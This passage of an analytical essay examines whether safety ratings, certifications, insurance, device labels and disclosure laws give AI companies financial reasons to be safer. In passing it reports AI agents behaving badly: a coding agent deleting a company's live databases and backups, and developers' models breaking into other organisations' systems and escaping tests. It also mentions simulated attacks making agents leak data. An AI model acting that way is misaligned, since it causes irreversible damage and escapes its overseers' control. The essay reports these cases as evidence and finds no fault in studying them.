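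Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, but its grade fell in Current Harms, the domain closest to what its products do. Z.ai slipped overall, although its grade in that domain improved. The institute had added two indicators to the domain, so the products may have changed less than the grades suggest. Still, the table shows that a company's overall score can rise while the evidence about its products gets worse.

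xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. The reviewers saw no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team, and they complained that passing a danger threshold in its framework wouldn't affect whether it released a model. The company had also stopped answering the institute's survey. Part of its lower score may therefore reflect what it no longer disclosed.

### Did the Index cause any of the improvements?

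Tegmark told Axios that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. His evidence was that more than half of them had answered it, up from almost none at the beginning, which he said "shows that they care."

The survey response rates partly support him. In 2024, only xAI and Zhipu AI engaged with the survey's questions, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta pointed to material they had already published. Five companies answered in December 2025 and five in July 2026, by which time Meta had started to reply and xAI had stopped. The share of companies answering fell from 63% to 56% between those two surveys because the institute had added a ninth company.

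Answering a survey also takes little effort and can raise a company's score. The Winter 2025 edition counted participation as an indicator, and the answers may improve scores on other indicators by filling gaps in the public evidence. Companies that reply presumably care about their grade, but they may not care enough to delay a product.

The companies' whistleblowing policies offer better evidence. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic and Google DeepMind to publish theirs in full, as OpenAI had done. By December, both had shared more details with the institute, and Anthropic had promised to release a public version soon. In Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group’s latest report card* (2025), Tegmark cited Google's openness about its policy as an example of progress.

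The institute's survey probably did get companies to disclose some of these details, since the timing fits and 16 of its 34 questions were about whistleblowing. But telling a rater about a policy is a smaller step than improving it, and neither Axios nor Tech Brew quotes a company that credits the Index with a change.

OpenAI's own policy shows that press coverage can be what causes a company to change. OpenAI published the policy only after media reports had revealed clauses that stopped people from criticising the company. The Index then rewarded OpenAI for its openness and encouraged competitors to match it. If they did so because of the Index, the rating helped to spread a kind of disclosure that journalists had first forced.

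The new safety frameworks are more likely the result of laws and government agreements than of the Index. All six companies in the first edition had already promised in Seoul to write frameworks. The Future of Life Institute itself observes that companies published and updated fuller versions as American and European legal deadlines approached. The Index may still have influenced what the companies wrote. In July 2025 it advised xAI to improve its draft framework, and xAI had published a final version by December. But xAI had other reasons to finish the draft, and its grade for the framework fell in the next edition.

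Companies often ignored the institute's harder requests. In December 2025 and again in July 2026, it told Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to replace vague danger thresholds with measurable ones. In three consecutive editions, it advised DeepSeek to publish a safety framework, without success. These requests are hard to accept because a company that commits to a precise threshold can be caught breaking it and may have to hold back a profitable model.

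Even a company that values its good grade may stop doing what earned it. In July 2025, reviewers praised Anthropic for not training its models on users' data and for running the only trials with human participants on whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. A month later, Anthropic began training on users' conversations by default. By December, the reviewers noted that its latest round of risk assessment hadn't included a human trial. Its overall score nevertheless rose from 2.64 to 2.67. The good grade clearly wasn't enough to keep Anthropic doing either thing, though this doesn't show that the grade made it relax, as some favourably rated companies in KLD's study may have done.

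The institute added DeepSeek to the Index in July 2025, Alibaba Cloud in December 2025 and Mistral in July 2026. The different dates in principle allow the kind of test that researchers ran on KLD's environmental ratings. But KLD added many companies at once, and with only three additions from two countries, a single new law or change of management could look like an effect of the rating.

Staff pressure is even harder to isolate, since the Index may work partly through it. An engineer who already wants more testing can show her manager the company's D grade and a list of what competitors do better. If the company then runs the tests, the rating and the engineer both contributed. Tegmark's phrase "internal discussions" may refer to something like this, but outsiders can't see it unless someone at the company describes it.

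### Have children's ratings changed the products?

It is also hard to prove that Common Sense Media's ratings have changed what companies do. Dixon's account of three years of testing doesn't name a product that a company changed because of a rating, but it is a short post about a conference talk, so the omission is weak evidence either way.

Any change could also have several other causes, including the lawsuits over children's suicides, the news coverage of them, and pressure from other raters on the same subject. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, attributes much of a fall in the Index's Current Harms scores to "horrific incidents" involving ChatGPT. If OpenAI adds a protection for teenagers, it may be acting on its lawyers' advice rather than responding to a rating.

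Product ratings make it easier to check whether companies have changed in response. Common Sense Media can have its testers hold the same conversation with a chatbot before and after a company announces a fix. If the chatbot used to encourage a simulated teenager to skip meals and now urges her to talk to an adult, the product has changed, regardless of the company's policies. The rating would deserve most of the credit if the testers had found a fault that no lawsuit or newspaper had mentioned, and the company then fixed that fault.

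### Promises without enforcement

Many ratings give companies credit for their commitments, so it matters whether the companies keep them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked 16 companies that had made eight promises to the American government, most of them in 2023. The promises included testing models before release, protecting model weights from theft and publishing reports on what the models can do.

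Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, keeping the original wording. A company got a point if its public documents showed that, by the end of 2024, it had done what it promised. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports, so each company largely controlled its own score.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

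A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. Only one of the eight required public reporting, and a company has good reason not to publish details of how it protects its model weights, since they could help thieves. Some of the 11 companies hardly develop models, so they may have had little to protect. Apple signed only in July 2024, about five months before the cut-off. The study does show that the public often couldn't tell whether companies had kept their promises to the government. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the agreement, which included no way to monitor compliance.

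The scores also can't show that the promises changed what companies did. OpenAI might have tested its models and reported the results anyway. It scored 83% on the White House commitments but got a D+ from the AI Safety Index in the same month that Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence. The commitments were vague and covered things that leading companies could do fairly easily, while the Index also assessed how companies would control AI more capable than people. A buyer could find a high or low score for the same company, depending on which promises the rater assessed.

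Several companies had made more demanding pledges to stop developing or releasing a model if it came too close to specified danger thresholds and they couldn't make it safe. By July 2026, the Index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned these pledges.

Nong told Krishan that Anthropic had once promised to pause on its own when a model crossed certain thresholds, but under its new policy it will consider pausing only if its competitors do the same. OpenAI added similar conditions, and Google DeepMind and Meta dropped their commitments to pause alone. Some of these companies have publicly called for a coordinated pause, but the reviewers gave them little credit because none was willing to go first and nobody had defined what would trigger the pause or who would decide.

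The companies can reply that pausing alone might only send customers to less careful rivals. Tegmark himself said people inside the companies feel trapped, because a company that stopped would "get their lunch eaten by their competitors". A conditional pledge may also be more honest than an unconditional one that a company would never keep. But if every company waits for the others, the pledges can't start a pause or slow the race as intended.

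The reviewers said this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board" and advised Anthropic to reverse it. The grades barely reflect this criticism. Of the four companies, only Google DeepMind got a lower grade for its safety framework than in December. OpenAI's grade stayed the same, and Meta's improved, probably because the new version of its framework was more detailed. Anthropic's rose from C+ to B-. That may be a gain of as little as 0.05 points, but a customer who looked only at the grade would have thought its framework had become stronger.

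## Do business and government buyers press harder than consumers?

Unlike an individual consumer, a large organisation can question an AI company about the evidence behind its safety grade. It employs people who can read a technical report, and it may spend enough to get an answer. AI Time Journal's *How to Choose an LLM Vendor in 2026* (2026) reports, from the companies' own figures, that businesses bring in more than 40% of OpenAI's revenue and that over 1,000 of Anthropic's business customers each spend more than $1 million a year. A customer spending $1 million brings in as much revenue as about 4,200 people on $20-a-month plans.

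Organisations also have more to lose from a faulty product, especially when they use AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own and have access to other software. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS deleted the company's live databases and backups in nine seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* A firm whose agent harms its customers may face lawsuits as well as the reputational damage assumed in Tsoy's model of client firms.

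Many businesses can easily move work between suppliers because they already use more than one. Digiday's *In graphic detail* cites March 2026 purchasing data from the company Ramp. Of the organisations that paid for generative AI, 84% used OpenAI and 56% used Anthropic, so at least 40% used both.

### What a business can check

A bank that buys an AI customer-service agent from a software firm may never deal with the developer of the underlying model. The bank's demands then affect the developer only if the software firm passes them on.

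The simplest tool is a questionnaire. eWeek recommends asking AI suppliers for current test results, independent testing where it exists, procedures for incidents, plans for monitoring after release, and an explanation of any change to their safety commitments. Asking about changed commitments would draw attention to the weakened pledges to pause, which the AI Safety Index's grades barely reflected. But a supplier can answer a questionnaire without changing anything. *AIUC-1 Has 51 Requirements. Here's Which Ones You Can Actually Automate* (2026), a blog post by the compliance software company Aguardic, advertises a service that drafts the answers.

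Certification brings in an outside auditor. The best-known certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI that two international standards bodies published in December 2023. According to Anda Bologa of CEPA, a policy think tank, the standard requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. Private firms do the auditing. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes the certificate as voluntary and typically valid for three years, with annual checks. The paper also notes that the standard doesn't define which risks are unacceptable, so contracts or laws have to do that.

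Model developers do have this certificate, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud and Microsoft. However, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that it shows only that a company has an audited process for dealing with AI risks, not that any particular system is safe. Companies can also certify just part of their business. Microsoft, for example, lists one certification as covering Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat.

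A buyer can use the certificate to rule out a supplier that has no such process, but not to choose between OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Their certificates may not have covered those tests, which is another reason for a buyer to check a certificate's scope.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) developed AIUC-1, a newer standard for assessing a particular AI agent as customers will use it. According to Sigman (2026) in *What is AIUC-1*, the process usually takes four to eight weeks. Sigman works for Schellman, which audits companies against the standard.

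1. AIUC compares the company's policies and safeguards with the standard and looks for gaps.
2. AIUC helps the company close them.
3. AIUC runs simulated attacks on the agent, such as attempts to make it leak data or misuse its tools.
4. An auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard.

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, reports that its product went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, and that the resulting certificate made the agents insurable. A buyer learns more about the tested risks from such a certificate than from one about management processes.

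But AIUC helps companies prepare for the certificate it issues, so it has a reason to want them to pass. AIUC disclosed its commercial interest in outside assessments in its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. It also warned that relying on a few assessors or testing methods could spread false confidence.

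AIUC-1 puts much less pressure on the developer of the model inside the agent. Aguardic counts 49 active requirements, and the only two that concern harm to society cover cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons. The agent's seller has to block such requests and obtain documents about the model developer's own tests. Aguardic calls getting these documents straightforward because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already publish them. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, the seller must also check how its model supplier handles data and security.

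Customers could reach further by insisting on contracts with audit rights, which let them, or an auditor they choose, inspect the supplier. The Financial Stability Board's draft guidance for financial firms discusses these rights and pooled audits, in which several customers share one inspection. An auditor could in principle examine how a developer tests its models before release. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) sets out procedures for auditing companies that develop and train models.

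The customer still needs enough bargaining power to get these rights. A bank that buys an agent from a software firm has no contract with the model's developer, so the software firm would have to negotiate access for the bank. Draft guidance that covers audit rights does not show that AI developers agree to them.

### What insurers will cover

Insurers can put pressure on AI users and developers by refusing to cover AI or by setting conditions on cover. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published three optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, explains that the broadest removes bodily injury, property damage and advertising claims from general liability cover, while the other two remove only some of these.

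The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion, which denies claims arising from the use of AI "by any person or entity" (quoted in National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*). By November, Lucas (2026) was reporting in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that AI exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies.

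A blanket exclusion leaves a firm to bear its own losses, which gives it a reason to use AI more carefully but no insurance-related reason to prefer a safer model. Suppose an insurer charges $50,000 to cover an agent built on one model and $80,000 for the same agent built on another, because the second did worse in simulated attacks. The firm would save $30,000 by choosing the safer model, but not if the insurer refused to cover either agent.

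*AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times, says some insurers test AI products in simulations before covering them, which amounts to an audit. Brokers and insurers told the Journal that insurance could force developers and users to adopt safeguards as a condition of cover.

For now, insurers carry too little of the risk to demand much from the largest AI companies. Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. Insurers that specialise in AI put the biggest developers' potential liabilities at tens of billions of dollars or more, though they benefit commercially from high estimates. Even a $10 billion liability would be 200 times Munich Re's maximum. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest companies would buy billions of dollars of cover but nobody sells it.

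Business users also get limited protection from insurance. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a cyber policy with a $5 million limit that might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. Insurers have few past losses to base prices on, so it is hard for them to offer a discount for a safer AI agent.

Not all insurers are withdrawing cover for AI. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* found that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying how existing cover applies to AI, not adding exclusions. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere if they did. An insurer that imposes strict conditions could lose customers in the same way.

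Insurers do have more reason than any single client to care about the underlying model, because one error in it could lead many clients to file claims at once. An executive at the broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 claims caused by the same AI provider's error. An insurer whose clients all use one model would therefore benefit if the developer tested that model more thoroughly. Some insurers have instead excluded failures that affect many customers at once from their coverage, which leaves their clients with the loss.

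| Tool | What it checks | Does it reach the model developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The supplier's own account | Directly only if the developer is the supplier |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages AI risks | Yes, but it doesn't certify that a model is safe |
| AIUC-1 | A particular agent and its safeguards | Mostly through documents and supplier checks |
| Audit rights | Whatever the contract allows | Yes, if the developer agrees |
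| Insurance exclusion | Nothing | Only if it applies to the developer's own policy |
| Insurance condition | The risks the insurer agrees to cover | If the developer buys cover, or if prices depend on the model |

### What business buyers ask for

Surveys suggest that business buyers care a lot about some kinds of safety. In the analyst firm Futurum's ranking of criteria for choosing an AI supplier, expertise came first, data handling and privacy second with 51%, and price third with 45%. Preventing catastrophic misuse was not among the top three.

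Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed technology chiefs at 100 of the world's largest companies. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports that OpenAI received 56% of these companies' spending on models, and 44% of the companies used Anthropic. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Still Leads in Enterprise AI Arms Race*, 65% preferred an existing supplier's product when one was available, citing trust, easier integration and simpler purchasing. A company may trust a supplier after years of working together without ever having looked at the supplier's safety tests.

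These findings are useful but not independent of the industry. Futurum is a commercial research firm, and Wang, Kahl and Xu wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. Buyers may also cite responsible-sounding criteria and then choose the cheapest product, as consumers sometimes do with ethical goods.

Reliability problems, however, cost businesses enough that they notice them without a survey. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic become AI consultants* describes the retailer Fnac's test of customer-support agents that used models from OpenAI and Google. The agents kept mixing up serial numbers, and the system reportedly worked only after another company, AI21 Labs, helped. OpenAI has been hiring hundreds of engineers to adapt its models for business customers, which suggests that demand for working agents changes how it spends money.

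The agent break-ins of 2026 gave businesses a reason to demand safer testing too, but no large customer seems to have publicly cancelled a contract because of them. Business contracts are usually confidential, so customers may have complained or moved some work elsewhere without the public knowing. Reuters noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed such incidents, so leaving one company might have meant moving to another with the same problem.

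Insurers reacted more visibly. MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their cyber policies to account for agents that act without direct instructions. They were asking, among other things, whether an AI agent counts as an attacker and who is liable for the losses it causes. Deciding who pays after an accident may eventually make developers more careful, but it doesn't require them to change how they test models.

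Business customers have chances to ask for more. Palazzolo reports in *It's Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren't Biting* that many large customers have been renegotiating their annual contracts with model developers. A customer could use its bargaining power to demand audit rights or notice of changes to safety policies, but it could also use it to get a lower price.

### Did safety win Anthropic its business customers?

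Anthropic's growth is the main evidence for the claim that safety attracts business customers. In Ramp's data, the share of AI-buying organisations that used Anthropic rose from 29% to 56% in the year to March 2026. VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's safety obsession became enterprise AI's killer feature* credits the company's approach to safety. The rival explanation is that Anthropic had better coding products, which businesses would have bought whatever its safety practices were.

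Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms can't explain much of this growth, because it came only at the end of the period. Businesses also don't seem to have been punishing OpenAI for being less safe. Its share fell by only about 2% over the year, so most of Anthropic's new customers probably added Claude to the models they already used.

Anthropic's adoption was almost the same in companies of every size, between 54% and 57%, while OpenAI's ranged from about 79% in the smallest companies to 91% in large ones. If concern about safety were driving Anthropic's growth, Anthropic should do best among large companies, which are more likely to have lawyers and security teams checking their suppliers. But large companies may have other reasons to choose OpenAI, such as existing contracts, so this rough test doesn't prove that safety had no effect.

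The evidence for the coding explanation is also incomplete. GitHub Copilot, a Microsoft product, was still the leading coding assistant at the large companies that Wang, Kahl and Xu surveyed. But Copilot lets users choose Anthropic's models, so its lead doesn't show that programmers preferred a competitor's model.

The answer depends heavily on what "safety" means. VentureBeat describes predictable behaviour, readiness for compliance checks, and stable operation. A programmer wants all of these from a coding agent, even if she never thinks about catastrophic risks. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may improve both its safety and its code, so the two explanations partly overlap.

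There is less evidence that businesses bought from Anthropic because of the promises that would cost it more to keep. Digiday notes that the company weakened its pledge to pause in the same week as the Pentagon dispute. Customers who valued the pledge had a reason to object, but the dispute got most of the attention. Digiday's figures end too early to show whether any business customers later left over the pledge.

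Most likely, businesses chose Anthropic because its products worked well for them, and some of its safety work helped. To show that safety itself attracts buyers, researchers would need to find out which model businesses choose when two are equally capable and reliable but one developer does more to protect outsiders.

### When the government wants fewer limits

Large buyers can also push a supplier to remove limits. Anthropic lost a $200 million Pentagon contract over its limits on military use. The Hans India's *OpenAI Faces Backlash After Pentagon AI Deal* reports that OpenAI instead signed a deal covering "all lawful purposes".

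On 3 March, the Defense Department banned Anthropic's products from its supply chain in two decisions, each based on a different law. Anthropic challenged both in court. In August, a California judge rejected the decision based on a law about adversaries compromising national security systems. The judge called it "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026).

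The government won the other case on 25 September. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court read the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act as covering suppliers with no hostile intent. The government's evidence included that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Department of War feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

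The department considers a model that refuses orders unreliable and therefore unsafe, while Anthropic considers some refusals a safeguard. The two could disagree about this even if they agreed on protection against hackers and accidental errors, so it's misleading to treat "safety" as one feature that every customer wants more of.

One of the three judges dissented, arguing that the law does require malicious intent. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that the majority attributed the ban to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its public statements about AI. That distinction matters for free speech, but it also makes the commercial risk clearer, because the majority accepted that a supplier could lose access to defence work after insisting on a limit.

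The ban puts pressure on private companies too. The department had already asked contractors to certify that they weren't using Anthropic's products. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors may have to find out where they use Claude in government work, report it, and stop if the department tells them to. This may also apply to their internal administration, depending on the case. A contractor that likes Anthropic's limits still has a reason to choose another model, especially if keeping two separate systems would be expensive.

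National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the conflict with the California ruling improves Anthropic's chances. Until a court overturns the ban, any AI company that refuses a term in negotiations with the military could lose more than the contract.

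### What organisations have reason to pay for

Businesses have the strongest reason to pay for data protection, reliability and resistance to attack. If an AI agent leaks confidential records, gives customers wrong information or follows a hacker's instructions, the company that uses it suffers. AIUC-1's tests largely cover these problems. Consumers can benefit too, because a developer that makes a model resist hostile instructions for a bank may use the same improvement in its consumer chatbot.

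Businesses have much less reason to pay for safeguards against misuse by other customers. A retailer loses nothing immediately if its supplier's model helps a stranger plan an attack. The retailer may ask for proof that its own agent blocks dangerous requests, but someone else can still use the same model without the retailer's safeguards.

The same applies to how developers control models during their own tests. When OpenAI's models escaped, they harmed Hugging Face but not OpenAI's ordinary business customers. A bank can carefully check its customer-service agent without learning whether the developer can contain its next model. If the bank is waiting for that model to make its programmers more productive, it also has little reason to pay for a delayed launch.

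A business might still pay for these practices if it feared that an accident would interrupt its supply. A customer that depends on one model could lose a lot if a court or regulator shut it down. But a buyer that fears disruption won't always prefer the more cautious supplier. Defence contractors that used Claude faced disruption because Anthropic had refused to remove a limit.

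## What would make buyers' pressure stronger, and which risks would it still miss?

A safety rating gives a careless company a financial reason to become safer only if the rating is valid, buyers see it, care about it and can switch, and the company would lose more revenue from their leaving than it would spend on being safer. Most proposals for strengthening buyers' pressure address only one of these conditions.

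### Labels on connected devices

One proposal is to show buyers the rating when they are choosing, as Los Angeles did with restaurant grades. Security labels on internet-connected devices, such as cameras and routers, are a closer comparison for AI. Buyers can't inspect a camera's security, which depends partly on software updates that the maker may never send, and a hacked camera can harm strangers as well as its owner.

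Morgner, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Security Update Labels*, proposed a compulsory label stating the date until which the maker guarantees security updates and how quickly it will fix a reported flaw. A maker that guaranteed nothing would have to say so on the box. To test whether shoppers would care, the researchers asked 1,466 people in Germany to choose between invented products, either home cameras or weather stations. In each of ten rounds, participants saw four products priced between €100 and €160 and could pick one or none. The products differed in seven features, so the researchers could estimate how much each affected the choice.

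| | Home camera | Weather station |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of guaranteed updates in the choice | 31% | 20% |
| Weight of price | 15% | 17% |
| Share choosing one model with no guarantee | 6.6% | 9.5% |
| Share choosing it with six years of updates and fixes within ten days | 53.4% | 32.7% |

Participants choosing a camera valued going from two years of updates to six slightly more than a price cut from €160 to €100. These are large effects, but nobody spent any money, and the researchers had explained every feature and tested participants' understanding. They also left out prices below €100, although real cameras started at €50. A wider range would probably have given price more weight. For about 30% of the people choosing weather stations, price counted for only 6% of the decision, which is hard to believe of real shoppers. Morgner and colleagues also cite a German study of labels showing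 how long a product would last. Shoppers in a simulated online shop noticed those labels but cared more about price and brand, and the security experiment didn't include brands.

In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (2023), Pardis Emami-Naeini and colleagues later tested 180 people in a purchase task designed to reward honest answers about what they would pay. Participants would pay significantly more for devices with better security and privacy. They put the highest value on cloud storage that didn't identify them and the lowest on an extra login step, mainly because it was inconvenient. Buyers might similarly pay for an AI company's privacy protections but resent safeguards that inconvenience them.

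Neither experiment tested whether people would pay to protect strangers. Morgner and colleagues raise this problem with the example of Mirai, a network of hijacked devices that attacked internet services in 2016. Thousands of the devices were in Latin America and some of the targets were in the United States, so the owners had little reason to pay for updates that would protect American businesses. The results are consistent with this concern, as participants gave updates more weight for cameras than for weather stations. They thought cameras were more likely to harm their owners, though either device can be hijacked to attack strangers.

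Singapore has had cybersecurity labels on devices in shops since 2020, with ratings from Level 1 to Level 4. According to the Atlantic Council (2022), 148 of the 176 labels issued by July 2022 were at Level 1. Many were for routers, which have to reach that level by law. By mid-February 2026, 870 products had earned a label, according to MDDI's *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers (Factsheet)* (2026). Singapore also has agreements with Finland, Germany, South Korea, Britain and Japan to recognise each other's labels, according to CAICT, a Chinese research institute, which should make it cheaper for manufacturers to join.

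It's still unclear whether shoppers choose the better-rated devices. Singapore judges its cybersecurity labelling scheme by counting labelled products, checking whether products move to higher levels, and surveying public awareness, according to Cybersecurity Magazine. All three measures can improve without labelled products selling any better. Makers have less reason to aim for a higher level if a Level 1 router sells just as well as a higher-rated one. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* lists a new TP-Link router that received a Level 1 label in May 2026.

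By then the government had decided to stop relying on shoppers to make routers more secure. In March it announced that every home router must reach Level 2 by the end of 2027, and it may require the same of internet cameras (Young, 2026, *Budget 2026*). Attackers had infected about 2,700 devices in Singapore the year before. The minister, Tan Kiat How, warned that criminals could use such devices "to launch attacks against others" without the owners knowing (Lim, 2026, *Wi-Fi routers sold in Singapore must have stronger security measures by 2027*). Singapore dealt with this harm to third parties by raising the legal minimum.

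The American label, the Cyber Trust Mark, has no results yet. The Biden administration announced it in July 2023, and the rules took effect in August 2024. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) paused the programme in June 2025 because UL Solutions, the testing company that was to run it, had ties to China. UL stepped down that December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026). In April 2026, the FCC chose a non-profit, the ioXt Alliance, to replace it (*Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance*, 2026). The FCC does not fund the programme, so the bodies that certify products share its running costs and charge manufacturers fees.

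*FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the new target in October. A month later, the FCC was still seeking comments on what the label should look like and what to do about products that break the rules (Geller, 2026, *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program*). The FCC hadn't settled the security requirements or the tests either, according to *FCC Moves To Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* (Legal 500, 2026), which also warns manufacturers that a label won't protect them from lawsuits and that claiming a product is secure carries legal risk.

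An AI label would raise the same arguments about who runs it, who pays and what to test, and AI products change much faster. The FCC proposes that manufacturers renew their certification every three years, but an AI company may replace its model several times in that period. The FCC's plan to have certifiers test products already on sale, and retest them after a reported attack, would suit chatbots better.

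### A film rating for AI

Dixon's complaint that every AI company sets its own safety standard is partly about the first link, since buyers can't compare companies that measure themselves differently. In ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposes a common voluntary rating modelled on film ratings. In the 1960s, American film studios faced different moral rules from one town to the next. The industry responded with a national system, whose ratings parents still use to decide what their children can watch.

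Frazier sees the same thing happening to AI as states pass conflicting laws on chatbots. Two states could require a children's chatbot to be "factually accurate" and still disagree about the right answer to a question on faith or sexual identity. A large company can afford separate versions of its product, but he puts the average startup's operating budget at just $55,000 a month.

Under his plan, developers could submit a product to an independent evaluator, who would test it against public criteria. A product that passed might carry a label such as "child-safe" or "mental-health appropriate". Because these labels concern a particular use, they would help a buyer such as a parent more than an overall company grade, which also counts things like whistleblowing policy.

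A rating scheme run by the industry may grade leniently, because developers that expect a bad grade can stay out of a voluntary scheme, and the rating body needs enough of them to take part. Morgner and colleagues raise a similar concern about device testing, where manufacturers may pick the laboratory with the quickest and most lenient tests. They also point out that certification can mislead buyers, who may assume that it covers the whole product when it covers only a few components.

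Film ratings give some support to the objection. In 2004, Kimberly Thompson and Fumie Yokota of Harvard found that films with a given rating contained more violence, sex and bad language than films with the same rating a decade earlier. The raters may have been following public taste, which Frazier counts as a strength of the system, but a parent who remembered what a PG-13 film used to contain would still have been misled. A similar drift in an AI rating would be harder to notice, because a parent can't watch every conversation a chatbot might have, as they could a film.

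Frazier anticipates the charge of "certification theater". He wants outside researchers and consumer groups to review the ratings, and a governing council whose members serve limited terms. His model for the council is the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and divides votes equally among business, environmental and community groups. He says this has kept it credible for three decades, though Greenpeace International, one of its founding members, left in 2018. He also wants state attorneys general to sue companies that lie about their ratings and to oversee the rating body.

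These safeguards would probably stop outright fraud, but they would do less about standards that are public, honestly applied and too low. A company that meets a weak standard and advertises the fact hasn't deceived anyone in the ordinary sense. Frazier also suggests that certification could reduce a developer's liability. That would attract developers but make a lenient rating more dangerous, because a company could use a weak certificate to defend itself against people its product had hurt. The FCC refused to offer such protection with its label, which makes the label less attractive to manufacturers but leaves them with more reason to be careful.

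Nobody has tried the scheme, so the case for it relies on analogies such as film ratings. Unlike a film, an AI product can change after it is rated and can affect people who don't use it. A "child-safe" label on a homework app would not show whether its developer could stop a future model from escaping a test.

### What the law makes companies publish

Ratings rely heavily on what companies choose to disclose. New laws have begun to make some of that disclosure compulsory, which could give raters better evidence.

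| Law | Applies from | What becomes public | What mainly goes to officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | January 2026 | Safety framework, and a report on each major new model | Reports of serious safety incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Safety framework | Reports of serious safety incidents |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Summary of training data | Technical documentation, incident reports |

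California's law puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require them to hire an outside auditor. A company can be fined up to $1 million for a false statement about catastrophic risk, so its published claims should be somewhat more reliable than its answers to a rater's survey.

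A rater could use these documents much as Wang and colleagues used the White House commitments. If a company's framework promises to test whether its models can help with biological weapons, and its report on a new model doesn't mention that test, the rater can mark the company down. Compulsory reports make it easier to tell a skipped test from an undisclosed one, though the law lets companies black out passages to protect trade secrets or public safety.

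The resulting grade would show whether companies keep their promises, not how dangerous their models are. Each company writes its own framework, so a company that promises little can easily keep its word, while a more ambitious competitor loses marks for missing one target. For the rater to compare risk, every company would have to run the same test or let the rater run it.

The evidence most useful to buyers may be the hardest to get. California collects reports of serious incidents, but its annual public summary will combine them and leave out the companies' names. Developers that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice send their safety frameworks and detailed reports on their models to the European Commission's AI Office, but have to publish summaries only in some circumstances. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model failed could help someone make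 it fail again. But it means officials will know more than any rater, and the public will have to rely on officials to act.

### Letting someone else choose

Most people will never read a safety rating, but an app store, a school or a phone maker can act on one for all of its users. Buyers would then not need to check ratings themselves, a need that is probably the biggest weakness of consumer pressure.

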